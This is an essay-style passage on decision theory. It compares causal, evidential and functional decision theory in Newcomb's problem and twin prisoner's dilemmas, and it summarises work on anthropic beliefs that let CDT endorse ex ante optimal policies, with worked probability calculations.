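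Neal discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which two embezzlers face the same sums, and recommends that each take the $1,000. He attributes any discomfort with this advice to moral intuition. This explanation is easier to accept for two people who merely come from the same population than for exact copies. He leaves open whether two identical runs of a program are two conscious beings or one. If they were one being, its single choice would send both payments, and CDT might recommend sending them.

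The twins also count against Neal's suggestion that accurate simulation makes functional decision theory superfluous. He is right that causal and functional decision theory both recommend taking one box when the predictor simulates a participant who cares about the money. But if the twins are selfish, functional decision theory recommends cooperation while causal decision theory still recommends defection.

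### Choosing beliefs that lead to the best policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer start from the ex ante optimal policy and ask what an agent would have to believe about its location for CDT to endorse that policy, even if nobody has literally simulated the agent. One possible justification for such a belief is that an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind.

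One can model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent's credence that it is the simulation is then 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA. Both are far above 1/1001, the threshold above which CDT recommends taking one box.

The same model works for any accuracy R above one half if the predictor simulates with probability 2R − 1. With SIA weights, CDT then recommends one-boxing whenever R is above 50.05%, the same threshold as EDT's (own calculation). An agent that used this model for Neal's 77% predictor would one-box, even though that predictor uses only statistics. Neal's verdict therefore depends on assuming that the predictor works as described. An agent that knows the predictor uses a list of categories has no ordinary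 reason to suspect that it is itself an entry on the list.

The general setting contains "dependants", which are parts of the environment, such as a predictor or a twin, whose policies depend on the agent's policy. A dependence function gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. This function describes what can be inferred about the dependant from the agent's policy, and need not describe a causal effect.

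In a harder example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice without remembering the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and, with probability 5/6, did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. There are six simulations in all, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being a simulation.

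Cooper and colleagues show that an exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function is a certain type of polynomial. If the function is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it, and the best policies in these models approach the best policies in the original problem. If the function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere, the simulations need to match it only near the agent's current policy.

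Their most general method, "generalised generalised thirding", assigns the agent's beliefs about its location without any simulations. The main result is that if all the dependence functions are differentiable, CDT with these beliefs endorses every ex ante optimal policy. It endorses the same policies as the simulation method for differentiable functions.

Newcomb's problem shows why the slope matters. Let q be the agent's probability of one-boxing and F(q) the probability that the box is full. The ex ante expected payoff is $1,000,000 × F(q) + $1,000 × (1 − q). Its slope is

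$1,000,000 × F′(q) − $1,000

where F′(q) is the slope of F. A CDT agent makes the same comparison if it gives the prediction a weight of F′(q) and the real choice a weight of 1. For the 75% predictor, F′(q) is one half, so the agent's credence in being the prediction is 1/3, as it was in the coin model (own calculation).

Despite this result, CDT may also endorse poor policies, as it does when Neal's predictor runs three simulations and the agent is sure to take both boxes. The version of CDT in the theorem requires a ratifiable choice and allows the agent to randomise. Cooper and colleagues report that in some problems whose dependence functions jump, no reasonable theory of self-location makes CDT compatible with the best policy every time. As a simple example of a jump, suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when q is at least one half. The best policy is q = 0.5, worth $1,000,500,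 but F has no slope there and a slope of zero everywhere else (own example).

A causal decision theorist can also question whether CDT should aim to match the "ex ante optimal policy". That policy is the one with the best expected outcome when the choice of policy is treated as evidence, as in evidential decision theory. If the predictor had read the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent planning at any later time would still choose to take both boxes, because its plan could no longer influence the prediction. The theorem shows which beliefs would make CDT give the evidential answer, but not that the agent's evidence supports those beliefs.

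An agent's suspicion that it is simulated is easiest to defend when the predictor actually runs something like the agent. It is much harder to defend in the case of a gene that causes both a harmless habit and a disease. The definition of a dependant seems broad enough to include the gene, since the agent's policy is evidence about whether the gene is present. But a CDT agent would have to take seriously the possibility that it is the gene in order to give up the habit for this reason (own example).
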